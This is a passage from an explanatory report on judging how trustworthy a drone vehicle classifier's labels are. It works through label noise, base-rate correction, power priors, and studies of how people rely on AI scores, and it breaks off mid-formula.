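For the farm lorries, this gives 0.85 − 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.95. With random mistakes, c is (1 − a)e, or 0.01 in the first example, and the formula gives 0.82 as before. The measured accuracy is too high whenever the model repeats more than half of the annotators' mistakes (c > e/2). If an operator knows that 10% of the labels are wrong, but not how many of those mistakes the model shares, they can conclude from a measured accuracy of 0.82 only that the true accuracy is between 0.72 and 0.92.

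To narrow this range, someone has to recheck some of the labels. A random sample of all the test images would include some of the farm lorries, where the model and the label are both wrong. Rechecking only the images where the model and the label disagree would miss these. It could also only raise the measured accuracy, because it finds labels that were wrong when the model was right. The checker also needs better evidence than the original annotators had, such as the vehicle's registration, or will probably make the same mistake again.

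### Cues that are missing from the test

A test with perfect labels can still miss a fault that came from the training data. Suppose the training images include an exercise in which every military truck had an orange panel on its roof, and none of the 1,000 test vehicles has one. One classifier learned to treat the panel as proof of a military truck, while another ignored it. Both give the same labels and scores on the test, so their accuracy and reliability diagrams are the same. On a road where aid lorries carry orange panels, only the first will keep labelling them as military trucks.

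*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves a general version of this. Two models are identical except for the weight they give to a feature that is absent from every test case. Any measure calculated from the test inputs, labels and outputs is the same for both models, but their accuracy in use can differ by almost 50 percentage points. If the feature is rare in the test instead of absent, the measures differ only slightly. The same construction describes a backdoor, in which someone adds images to the training set so that a particular marking triggers a wrong answer.

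The proof shows that such a pair of models can exist, and Shakhovska and colleagues don't claim that deployed models typically have this fault. They conclude that finding the fault requires looking at how the model reaches its answers. A datasheet might also help, since their theorem covers only what test results can reveal. An operator who reads that the trucks in one exercise all carried orange panels has a reason to doubt the label on an aid lorry. But this works only if the dataset's creators noticed the panels and recorded them.

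Researchers use the term "shortcut learning" for reliance on a cue like the panel. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (2022) attributes it partly to incomplete training and test data.

### Comparing the current image with the training images

An operator can't look through 40,000 training images for one that resembles the quarry, but software can. A common method looks for nearest neighbours:

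1. Run every training image through the network and save the list of numbers, called features, that it computes shortly before its final answer.
2. Compute the features of the new image and find the training images with the most similar ones, say the ten nearest.
3. Compare the average distance to these neighbours with the usual distance for ordinary test images.
4. Check how many of the neighbours have the same label as the one on the screen.

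The result is a familiarity signal, like the reliability score in the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues.

Developers can convert distances into probabilities using labelled images that the model did not train on. Suppose they sort 1,000 such images by distance. The classifier labels 94% of the 800 closest to their neighbours correctly, and 74% of the 200 farthest away. Overall accuracy is 90%, but the operator can use the distance to assign a higher probability to labels on familiar vehicles than to labels on unfamiliar ones, which improves resolution. However, the snowy images from the quarry may all be farther from their neighbours than any of those 200, in which case the developers have no accuracy figure for them.

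The signal can also miss errors on familiar images. Suppose the quarry company bought old army trucks to carry gravel. The nearest neighbours of a photo of one would all be military trucks of the same model, so the image would look familiar even though the label "military" was wrong. Neither the signal nor the classifier's scores reveal a change in the base rate. As *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) states, only a shift in the inputs can be identified without the true labels.

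An unfamiliar image is not always hard to classify. A truck in an unusual shade of green may be far from every training image and still be easy to classify. *Recent Advances, Applications, and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2024) summarises a discussion whose participants thought it feasible to measure how far data have shifted but much harder to interpret the shift. Shakhovska and colleagues similarly criticise anomaly detectors for flagging unusual inputs without indicating how reliable the predictions are.

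The distances also depend on the features the network has learned. If it never learned to detect number plates, two trucks that differ only in their plates will count as identical. Errors in the training labels matter too. If canvas-covered farm lorries were mislabelled in the training data, a new one could have neighbours that are all labelled "military truck".

Familiarity signals can still be useful for ranking. Shakhovska and colleagues built a monitor that uses only unlabelled inputs. On texts about climate change, its readings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the model's errors up to six years later. When they used it to withhold doubtful predictions, errors fell by 28%. A unit could use such a signal to choose which labels the patrol checks first.

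Prediction sets, which Aaron Roth described at the National Academies workshop, also have a problem with unfamiliar images. Developers build them by using labelled images to measure how far the correct label usually is from the model's prediction, then including every label within that distance. In the standard method, the 95% guarantee holds only if new images come from the same distribution as those labelled images, so it wouldn't cover the quarry.

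### What people do with information about the data

Researchers have presented people with label samples, datasheets, similar images and the conditions a system had observed. Some studies measured only how people felt about the system, while others also checked whether people's judgements were correct.

#### Studies of trust and reliance

Chen and Sundar showed 430 people a website that supposedly recognised facial expressions. Before seeing any results, participants looked at a sample of the training images with their labels. About half of the participants saw only correct labels, and the rest saw a sample with half the labels wrong. Accurate labels raised the perceived credibility of the training data by about 3 points on a seven-point scale, and people who found the data more credible trusted the system more. Whether participants had labelled some of the images themselves made no significant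 difference.

About a third of the participants then saw the system classify two white faces correctly and two Black faces incorrectly. In this group, the credibility of the data no longer affected whether people considered the system competent and reliable, but it still affected their willingness to follow its advice. Despite the errors, those who had seen accurate labels remained more willing, by roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points on a seven-point scale. This is worrying for anyone who wants operators to put measured performance ahead of a description of the data.

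Chen and Sundar measured this willingness, which they call behavioural trust, with three questionnaire items rather than by observing reliance. Distrusting the system with bad labels was reasonable, because labels that are wrong half the time in a choice between happy and sad carry no information. But the website had no AI behind it, so there was no true accuracy to compare with people's beliefs, and we don't know whether they distrusted the system by the right amount.

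Evidence that good labelling raises trust therefore doesn't show that people become better calibrated. Flawless training labels don't affect how common military trucks are on a particular road, so an operator who responds to them by giving all the classifier's outputs a higher probability may do worse, as in the earlier example of the contractor's demonstration.

Anik and Bunt tested fuller explanations of training data, based on datasheets. They gave 27 people explanations for four systems, including one that recommends bail decisions and one that recognises speakers. Two of the explanations had obvious warning signs, such as small samples, unbalanced demographics and known problems. On a trust scale from 6 to 42, the median was 26.5 for the systems with warning signs and 31 for the others. So people did respond to the content, although 5 of the 27 said that simply being given an explanation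 increased their trust.

Some of the reasoning in the interviews was the kind an operator needs, because it used the coverage of the training data to judge a single decision. One participant imagined being an applicant from India whom an admissions system had rejected. They said they would check how much of the training data came from Indian students, and would doubt the result if it was only 1%. The study had no group without explanations and measured trust and perceived fairness by questionnaire, so it can't show whether people's estimates became more accurate.

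*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, reports a 32-person study that varied the amount of detail in the explanations. Detailed explanations increased perceived trust, fairness and understanding, and participants preferred them even though they took more mental effort. Hiding the details until people asked for them did not noticeably reduce the effort, although it made people feel that they had learned more. The study also assessed understanding through participants' critiques of the system, which is closer to a test of knowledge than a trust rating is. However, a person may understand a dataset well and still not know how often the model is right in a particular setting, such as a snowy quarry.

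Showing people how closely an input resembles the training data has similar effects on their attitudes. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) reports that several methods accurately distinguished data like a model's training data from other data. In an online study, people saw this information as a confidence score. They trusted predictions with high scores more and were more willing to base a medical decision on them. This is the right response if the score tracks accuracy, but telling two datasets apart is easier than telling right labels from wrong ones. Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) also deals with shifted inputs, but it studies reliance, which, like trust, differs from the probability people would give that a prediction is right.

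#### Studies of correct judgement

*Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested whether similar images help people predict a classifier's mistakes. The classifier decided whether photographs were about baseball. For each of 60 photographs, 149 online workers gave their own answer, predicted the classifier's, and then saw the classifier's actual answer. After the first 20 photographs, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours, as measured by the classifier's features.

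| Average number of correct predictions | Photographs alone | With neighbours from the second block |
|---|---|---|
| First block of 20 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Second block of 20 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Third block of 20 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The neighbours helped, but people who saw them scored barely better than someone who always predicted that the classifier would be right. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the classifier was right on 14 of every 20, so that person would have scored 14. People who did not see the neighbours scored lower than that. Those who saw them did better when most of the neighbours belonged to the class that the classifier chose than when few did. The test was hard because the researchers had deliberately picked photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other class.

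People who saw the neighbours were right more often than people who didn't, but were slightly less confident in their predictions (4.75 compared with 4.89 on a seven-point scale). Confidence was no more closely related to accuracy in one group than in the other, so seeing the neighbours didn't help people tell which of their predictions to believe.

The neighbours also made people worse at recognising baseball. Their own answers were 99% correct in the first block but fell to 92% and 93% in the next two, while the group without neighbours stayed at about 98%. For one photograph, accuracy was 56% with neighbours and 99% without. People could normally judge these photographs at a glance, so an operator looking at a blurred vehicle beside four clear pictures of military trucks might be influenced even more. Operators should probably record their impression of an image before seeing its neighbours.

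Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), researchers connected with the US Air Force, studied what happens when a model is given things it was never trained to recognise. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, they told 130 people that a model had learned to classify only cats and dogs. In each of five rounds, people had 18 seconds to check the model's labels on 15 pictures and correct any mistakes. Five labels per round were wrong, and all five had a yellow border to indicate low confidence. The mistakes were on cats and dogs for one group and on other animals, such as squirrels, for the second group.

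| | Mistakes on cats and dogs | Mistakes on other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels corrected per round, out of 5 | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| Time per correction | 9.6 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
| Rating of how understandable the model's process was, out of 5 | 2.85 | 3.18 |

People who saw mistakes on other animals worked faster and felt they understood the model better, but they corrected fewer of its mistakes. The researchers suggest that these people may have become complacent, but warn that the difference was small and could be due to chance. Ratings of the model's performance and willingness to rely on it did not differ significantly between the groups. If the study had used only a questionnaire, the group that corrected fewer mistakes would have looked better because it reported better understanding.

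The borders were also always accurate, with every yellow label wrong and every green one right. Some participants noticed this but still checked all the pictures because they didn't trust the model. The truck classifier is unlikely to flag its errors so reliably, because its softmax score for a combine harvester may well be high.

Karen Feigh's group, mentioned in the first section, gave people information about the current case. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2022) had 90 people decide whether to land a probe on Mars. Some first saw the conditions the computer used (satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry). Everyone then studied charts of the proposed landing, made a decision, saw the computer's advice and decided again.

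Before people saw the computer's advice, their agreement with it was mostly between 80% and 95% if they had seen the conditions, compared with 60% to 85% if they hadn't. The computer was always right, so those who had seen the conditions also made more accurate first decisions. After the advice, agreement was about 90% in every group. Those who hadn't seen the conditions switched to the computer's answer more often, which the researchers call over-reliance, although every switch corrected a wrong answer.

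The workshop proceedings cite this experiment for the finding that people became better at noticing the AI's mistakes. But the computer in this experiment made no mistakes, so the evidence must come from later work. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) describes a second experiment in which the computer did make mistakes. Seeing the conditions helped people recognise when the computer was wrong and in what kinds of situation, and made them less likely to over-rely on it.

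They then compared this information with one-sentence explanations of the computer's advice, using data from 180 people, some of whom had taken part in the earlier experiments. The explanations always supported the advice, even when it was wrong. People's final decisions agreed with the computer equally often with either kind of information, but those who saw the conditions over-relied on it less and were better at identifying the circumstances in which it made mistakes. For the drone operator, the equivalent would be a line under the label with the altitude, the light and the state of the lens. The operator could compare these with the conditions on the datasheet, but couldn't work out from either how far to lower the 0.90.

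## Combining the evidence into one probability

The operator now has a score of 0.90, a model card, a datasheet, and a count of 14 correct labels out of 40 from this road. The commander wants one probability, which takes two short calculations. The first corrects the model card's result for how common military trucks are on this road, and the second combines the corrected figure with the local count.

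### Correcting for the base rate

According to the card, 90% of the labels scored around 0.90 were right, but half the vehicles in that test were military trucks. Suppose the test produced 400 such labels, 360 on military trucks and 40 on civilian vehicles, and the unit estimates that military trucks make up only 10% of the traffic on the road. Military trucks are then a fifth as common on the road as in the test (10% instead of 50%), and civilian vehicles are 1.8 times as common (90% instead of 50%). If the drone filmed as many vehicles as the test contained, it would produce 72 of these labels on military trucks and 72 on civilian vehicles, so a label scored around 0.90 would be right half the time.

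Odds give the same answer more quickly:

$$\text{corrected odds} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

Here s is the score, π<sub>0</sub> is the share of military trucks in the test, and π is their share on the road. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9, the test odds are 1, and the local odds are 0.1/0.9. The corrected odds are 9 × (0.1/0.9) = 1, a probability of 0.50. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses this correction for medical models, which developers often deliberately train on a more even mix of cases than doctors see.

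On the log-odds scale, the correction adds a constant, as Platt scaling does. Here the constant is −2.197, which lowers a score of 0.99 to 0.92 but a score of 0.70 to 0.21. A classifier with a good reliability diagram can still need this correction. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example in which even the best possible classifier, perfectly calibrated on the original mix of classes, needs correcting when the mix changes.

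#### What the correction assumes

The formula assumes that military trucks and civilian vehicles each look the same on this road as they did in the test. Flores and colleagues consider this kind of assumption reasonable for many diagnoses, because a disease produces the same symptoms whether it is rare or common. It is less safe for civilian vehicles, which could be mostly cars on one road and mostly lorries on another.

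If the classifier reports a score for every class, the operator's software can correct each score separately. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes the ratio for this correction: a class's share of local traffic divided by its share of the test. The software multiplies each score by its ratio, then divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the scores are 0.90 for military truck, 0.07 for civilian lorry and 0.03 for anything else, and the shares in the test were 50%, 15% and 35%. If the local shares are 10%, 60% and 30%, the corrected probabilities are 0.37, 0.58 and 0.05. The most likely class is now civilian lorry, so the label should change too.

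The score also has to be a meaningful probability before the correction, as Flores and colleagues point out. In the top bin of the truck classifier's early version, the average score was 0.96, but only 84% of labels were right. If half the vehicles in that test were military trucks, correcting the 0.96 gives 0.73, while correcting the true 0.84 gives 0.37, so the correction increases the error from 12 points to 36.

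The unit also has to know the local share, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Military trucks as a share of local traffic | Corrected probability for a score of 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.32 |
| 6.9% (the road in the first section) | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.69 |

A patrol could estimate the share of military trucks in the traffic by counting vehicles for an hour. If it can't, the operator can make a rough estimate from the classifier's labels and the card's error rates. The classifier correctly labels 90% of military trucks and wrongly gives 10% of other vehicles the same label. If a share π of the traffic is military trucks, it will therefore put the label on 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) of all vehicles. If 18% of vehicles get the label, π is 10%. This again assumes that the error rates are the same on the road as in the test.

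### Adding the local sample

The card's estimate is now 0.50, and the estimate from the patrol's count is 0.35. A simple way to combine them is to treat the card's estimate as if it came from earlier checks on this road. If the unit gives the card as much weight as 20 checks, an estimate of 0.50 counts as 10 right and 10 wrong. Adding the patrol's 14 right and 26 wrong gives 24 right and 36 wrong, so the combined estimate is 24/60 = 0.40.

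In statistical notation, the unit starts from a Beta(10, 10) distribution, called the prior, and ends with Beta(24, 36), called the posterior. A Beta distribution describes what someone believes about an unknown share, here the share of such labels that are right. Its mean is the first number divided by the sum of both. Under Beta(24, 36), there is a 95% probability that the share lies between about 0.28 and 0.53.

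This interval estimates the long-run share of correct labels on this road. The operator should state its mean, 0.40, as the probability that the label for the vehicle on the screen is correct.

The result depends on how much weight the card gets:

| Weight of the card, in checks | Right and wrong after adding the local sample | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 and 28 | 0.36 | 0.23 to 0.51 |
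| 20 | 24 and 36 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.53 |
| 100 | 64 and 76 | 0.46 | 0.38 to 0.54 |

All three estimates are far below 0.90, and their intervals all end below 0.70, the level at which the unit reports a truck as confirmed. The operator would therefore order a second look whichever weight the unit had chosen. The weight also matters less as local checks accumulate. If the classifier were right in 140 of 400 checks, the three estimates would be 0.35, 0.36 and 0.38.

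The unit can do the same calculation separately for the open road and the village, which improves resolution. Suppose it estimates that military trucks are 20% of traffic on the open road and 2% in the village. The base-rate correction alone gives 0.69 and 0.16. The patrol found 12 of 18 labels right on the open road and 2 of 22 in the village. If the card again counts as 20 checks in each place, the combined estimates are 0.68 and 0.12. An operator who used 0.50 as the starting point for both places would get 0.58 and 0.29, because the shared starting point pulls the two estimates together.

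### How much weight the card deserves

Statisticians call this kind of discounting a power prior. Ibrahim and Chen proposed it in 2000 for combining a new study with an older one. *hdbayes* (2025), a paper about a statistics package, describes the method as raising the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. For simple counts, this means multiplying the old counts by that power. A power of 0 ignores the old data, and a power of 1 counts them in full. The effective number of old observations is their actual number multiplied by the power.

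The 400 labels on the card are worth fewer than 400 checks even before any discount. After the base-rate correction, the result depends mostly on the 40 wrong labels, and a share of 0.50 estimated this way is about as uncertain as one from 144 direct checks. To make the card worth 20 checks, the unit would use a power of 20/144, or about 0.14. (Strictly, a power prior discounts the raw data, while this example corrects them first.)

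Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the best weight. For a share, it is

$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{N_0} + 2D}, \qquad D = p_0 \ln\frac{p_0}{q} + (1-p_0)\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-q}$$

N<sub>0</sub> is the number of old observations, p<sub>0</sub> is the share in the old data, and q is the true share in the new setting. D measures how far apart p<sub>0</sub> and q are. "Best" means the lowest expected penalty on the logarithmic scale that developers use in training.

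If p<sub>0</sub> is 0.50 and the true local share differs from it by 11 points, D is about 0.025, and even a very large test is worth only about 20 local checks. The limit is about 100 checks for a difference of 5 points and about 4 for a difference of 23 points. These three differences would justify the three weights in the table. For a test worth 144 checks, the formula gives slightly lower weights of 59, 18 and 4, which changes the estimates by at most 0.02. A contractor can't make up for a real difference between test and road conditions by adding more test images of the same kind.

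Giving the old data full weight can be worse than ignoring them. If the unit treated a test of 1,000 vehicles as 1,000 local checks, the patrol's 40 results would move the estimate only from 0.50 to 0.49.

The unit can't simply apply the formula, because it requires q, which is what the unit is trying to find out. The datasheet and the card can help it guess. If the developers tested on similar roads, in the same season and with the same camera, the unit might expect a difference of about 5 points. If the enemy has since repainted its trucks, 11 or 23 might be more realistic, and for the snow-covered quarry the card may be almost useless. But a datasheet doesn't show how much accuracy falls when the data contain no snow, so the weight remains a judgement, though it can be a rough one. Reznik calculates that using twice the best weight makes the result only slightly worse, and that an order-of-magnitude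 estimate of D is good enough.

A low weight is appropriate when the test could be wrong in either direction. If the unit knows the direction of the error, it should correct the card's figure before weighting it. For example, if an audit found random errors in 10% of the test labels, the unit can use the formula in the previous section to recover the true accuracy, and should then reduce the weight only for the uncertainty that remains.

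Drug regulators make similar judgements. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, whose main analysis included data from an earlier trial. It also discusses two diabetes drugs for children, for which supporting analyses used results from adults. The reviewers accepted this because the disease works similarly in both groups, even though it progresses differently. An operator needs to reason in the same way about what causes a classifier's errors when deciding whether a test in one place is good evidence about a road in another.

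According to *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA asks companies in its draft to look for all relevant earlier data, including unfavourable studies, to specify the prior in advance, and to state the prior's influence as a number of observations. A unit could easily adopt all three rules. Fixing the weight before the patrol returns is particularly important, because anyone who has already seen the result of 14 out of 40 can choose a weight that gives the answer they want.

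Other methods estimate the weight from the data. *From priors to performance* (2026) reviews one of these, the normalized power prior, which treats the weight as another unknown with its own prior. This avoids picking a number by hand, but Reznik cites proofs that the method always discounts the old data somewhat, even when they fit the new data perfectly. With only 40 local checks, it seems simpler to try several weights, as in the table, and see whether the decision changes.

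### Who should do the sum

An operator watching a live feed has little time to combine this evidence. The display could apply the corrections automatically and show 0.40 instead of 0.90. Alternatively, it could show the base rate, the local count and the model card's result, and leave the final estimate to the operator, who may have information the software lacks.

#### The case for correcting the score

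*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) cites earlier research on why people are bad at this calculation. They may not know the base rate, may ignore it, or may confuse the chance of an alarm given a threat with the chance of a threat given an alarm. The drone operator would make the last mistake by reading "finds 90% of military trucks" as "90% of military truck labels are right".

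Their own experiment tested which figures help. Sixty students kept a drifting circle centred on a screen while a detector searched drone images for a person. They could check the images themselves, but only by leaving the tracking task. Each student did 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one. One group saw the detector's predictive values, another saw its overall accuracy, and a third saw its hit rate and correct rejection rate (the share of threats it detected and the share of harmless scenes it passed). A threat was present in 30% of trials, but nobody told the students this.

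| Figures shown | Accepted "no threat" without checking (less / more reliable detector) | Total score out of 15 (less / more reliable detector) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% / 91% | 11.0 / 12.2 |
| Overall accuracy | 47% / 80% | 10.6 / 12.2 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 38% / 60% | 9.9 / 11.4 |

When the less reliable detector reported no threat, it was right 92% of the time, so most of the checking was wasted. Showing students predictive values reduced this checking the most. Students who saw the hit and correct rejection rates did worse on the tracking task and had lower total scores than the other two groups. Reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

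The experiment supports the case for correction less strongly than the table suggests. The benefit came when the detector reported no threat. When it raised an alarm, which is closer to a "military truck" label, the groups did not differ significantly. Du and colleagues also treat it as ideal to accept "no threat" reports as often as they are right, for instance 92% of the time. But if all these reports look alike, someone trying to score the most points should check either all of them or none, depending on how much a check lowers their score. Since the students didn't know the base rate, those who saw the hit rate couldn't calculate a predictive value. The study shows that operators shouldn't get error rates alone, but it didn't test whether they can use error rates together with a base rate.

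Operators might be able to combine the evidence if the display used counts. Du and colleagues cite research in which people reasoned more accurately with frequencies than with probabilities. For the truck classifier, the display could say: "Of 1,000 vehicles on this road, about 100 are military trucks. The classifier correctly labels 90 of them as military trucks, but it also gives that label to 90 other vehicles that are not." Most people can see from these counts that half the vehicles labeled as military trucks are something else.

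Combining a count with a score is harder. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, people responded only weakly to tallies, by 4 or 5 points. An operator who responded as weakly to "14 of 40 correct" would still report a probability of about 0.85. This is probably the best argument for letting software do the calculation.

People who have their own view of a case may also give it too much weight. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. The best policy in the study was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's predictions as well added almost nothing. This applies less to the drone operator, who can't make out the vehicle and so has little information of their own to overestimate.

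#### The case for informing the operator

Software can correct a probability using only the information it has been given. If it has a built-in base rate of 10% and a convoy arrives, it will keep lowering the probability that each label is right, even though most labels are now correct. An operator who sees only the corrected probability can't tell that the base rate is out of date.

A calibrated score can also mislead someone who has other information. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) assumes that a sensible person puts more faith in a higher score, other things being equal. It proves that in some situations nobody who follows this rule can make the best decisions, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative.

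For example, suppose convoys raise dust, which blurs the image and lowers the score. The operator sometimes hears over the radio that a convoy is expected. The table shows how often labels with two corrected scores are right.

| | Corrected score 0.40 | Corrected score 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy expected | 32 of 40 right (80%) | 30 of 50 right (60%) |
| No convoy expected | 8 of 60 right (13%) | 30 of 50 right (60%) |
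| All labels | 40 of 100 right | 60 of 100 right |

The bottom row shows that the scores are calibrated. The radio reports are useful too, since 69% of labels are right when a convoy is expected and 35% when it isn't. But when a convoy is expected, labels scored 0.40 are more likely to be right than labels scored 0.60. The unit's rule is to report a truck when the probability that the label is right is 0.70 or above, so the operator should report only the labels in the top left cell. An operator who trusts higher scores more can't do this, because they would report the labels scored 0.60 whenever they reported those scored 0.40.

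To remedy this, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the score separately for each level of the person's confidence. The operator would first record their confidence, and the screen would then show 0.80, 0.60 or 0.13, depending on what they recorded.

The researchers checked the theory against 15,063 predictions by 471 people in four tasks, including dating paintings and recognising cities. People raised their confidence when the classifier's was higher, whatever they had thought beforehand. They did better with the classifier's help than alone in all four tasks. With paintings, for example, the area under the curve was 0.73 for people alone, 0.82 for people with help and 0.87 for the classifier. People with help beat the classifier only at recognising cities, where its scores fitted best with their own confidence. The researchers ask readers to treat this result with caution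 because the tasks differed in many other ways.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a follow-up experiment on 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's calibrated probability and could change their guess. The researchers chose which cards people saw to control how well the AI's probabilities fitted with people's own confidence. People whose first guess was the worse one switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often in the groups where the fit was good than in the group where it was poor.

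However, these groups had seen different cards. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers kept the poorly aligned group's cards and adjusted only the AI's figures, using data from 302 other participants. This improved people's final guesses by about 2 points. Few drone units could collect that much data on their operators' confidence, and the gain would probably be small.

The two positions are compatible. Software is better than the operator at the arithmetic on the base rate and the local count, but only the operator has the radio report. The screen could therefore show the corrected probability and the figures behind it, for example "0.40, assuming 10% military trucks; 14 of 40 checked labels correct". The operator would then adjust the 0.40 only for information not already shown there. None of these experiments tested such a display.

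### Counting the same evidence twice

The operator can add a new piece of evidence by multiplying the odds. Suppose the radio report of a convoy is three times as likely when the vehicle in view is a military truck as when it isn't. A probability of 0.40 is odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying by three gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67. This is valid only if, given what the vehicle really is, the report is independent of the evidence already used to reach 0.40. If the report came from another drone running the same classifier, both drones may have mistaken the same lorry for a military truck, and multiplying by three would raise the odds far too much.

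The base rate is the easiest thing to count twice. The patrol's 14 out of 40 already reflects how rare military trucks are on this road, because the patrol checked labels from this road. Only the model card's figure needs correcting for the base rate. An operator who corrects the combined 0.40 again because military trucks are rare will get 0.07. The base rate is also counted twice if the software corrects the score without indicating it and the operator then lowers the score again out of habit.

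Local samples can overlap as well. The first section described an earlier check in which 40 of 100 labels were right. If the model and the conditions were the same, the unit can add these labels to the later sample. With the card still worth 20 checks, the total is 64 right out of 160, which is again 0.40 but with a narrower interval of 0.33 to 0.48. But if the 40 labels in the later sample were among the earlier 100, they have been counted twice, and the interval is narrower than the evidence supports.

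The commander may receive the operator's report, see the 0.90 on a shared video feed and hear from an analyst who used the same feed. All three depend on one classifier, even though they look like separate sources. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, warn of a related problem in intelligence work, where errors build up as one model's output becomes another's input.

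### Reporting the result

A probability of 0.40 can come from 40 checks, from 4,000, or from a guess. The commander should know which, because it affects how easily new evidence could change the number. British intelligence analysts express the probability in words from a standard list, the Probability Yardstick, and separately describe how sound the judgement is with an Analytical Confidence Rating. The professional standards behind this practice followed an official review of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, which found that several key judgements made before the 2003 war did not reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them.

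Hughes and colleagues studied how to extend this practice to AI. They work with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute and did the study for two UK intelligence bodies. They held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials used invented classifier outputs to respond to a threat to an election.

The officials questioned the AI's findings much more than they would have questioned other intelligence. A few wanted to know how the developers had trained and evaluated the model and how it had performed in the past. Others felt lost, and one said they knew too little about AI to decide. The researchers recommend an assessment that anyone can understand, with technical details available on request. That seems sensible, although the exercise didn't compare different formats or measure whether the officials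 understood the uncertainty.

They also suggest that analysts reduce the technical figures to the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, then merge these into a single rating of "statistical confidence" that would influence both the probability and the confidence statement. For a classifier, this risks another form of double counting. Low accuracy on this road has already lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.40. If it also lowers the confidence rating, the commander will think the 0.40 is poorly supported, when a large local sample might support it very well. The confidence statement should depend on how much relevant evidence there is and on what nobody has checked.

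Neither statement should be adjusted for the consequences of a mistake. The unit's threshold already accounts for the danger of missing a military truck, so the operator should not report 0.60 for that reason. Someone who considers a false report and a missed truck equally bad should act at 0.50, while the unit's threshold of 0.70 implies that a false report is a little over twice as bad. As Flores and colleagues explain, a calibrated probability lets people choose a threshold that reflects how bad they consider each kind of mistake. The commander can no longer do this if the operator has adjusted the number without saying so.

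For the vehicle on the screen, the operator could report: "Possible military truck, probability about 40%. Moderate confidence: a patrol checked 40 similar labels on this road and 14 were right. No checks after dark." The operator leaves out the 0.90 because the commander would probably remember it best. Because the estimate is below 0.70, the operator sends the drone lower for a second look.

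## Testing whether operators' estimates have improved

If the second look shows that the vehicle is a milk lorry, that doesn't make 40% a bad estimate, because six in ten such labels are wrong. To find out whether the model card, the local count and the datasheet have made operators' estimates more accurate, the unit has to collect many estimates, including some from operators who never saw this information.

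### Designing the experiment

The organisers first choose one version of the classifier, run it on images from the drone's flights, save the labels and scores, and draw a random sample. A patrol or an independent analyst then establishes what each vehicle was without seeing the classifier's output, and the cases stay fixed from then on.

Next, the organisers toss a coin three times for each operator, to decide separately whether the operator receives the model card, the local count and the datasheet. This creates eight groups, from operators with no information to operators with all three kinds. It is more efficient than three separate experiments, because about half the operators receive each kind of information and everyone contributes to all three comparisons. The organisers can also see whether one kind of information makes another unnecessary. For example, the card might help only operators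 who lack a local count.

For each case, operators see the image, the label and the score, and state the probability that the label is correct. They don't learn the answers until the end, since otherwise every group would build up its own local count. For a similar reason, the count that some operators receive must come from vehicles not in the test.

Before recruiting anyone, the organisers should work out how much the information could help. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared people with an ideal decision-maker who uses the available information perfectly. They applied this comparison to an earlier experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. The ideal decision-maker did only slightly better than someone who always followed the AI, so the experiment had little chance of showing that people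 and AI do better together than the AI does alone.

In the truck test, the organisers can compare the Brier score someone would get by repeating the classifier's scores with the Brier score of software that applies the corrections from the previous section. If the two are nearly equal, operators have little to gain from correcting the classifier's scores in these cases.

### Rewarding honest answers

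Operators may not report the probability they believe. One may prefer a high number because it sounds decisive, and another may choose 50% to avoid blame. Paying for accuracy gives them a reason to be honest, but only if they can expect the highest payment when they report their true estimate.

Suppose an operator believes that a label has a probability q of being right, but states p. The squared error that the operator should expect is

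$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

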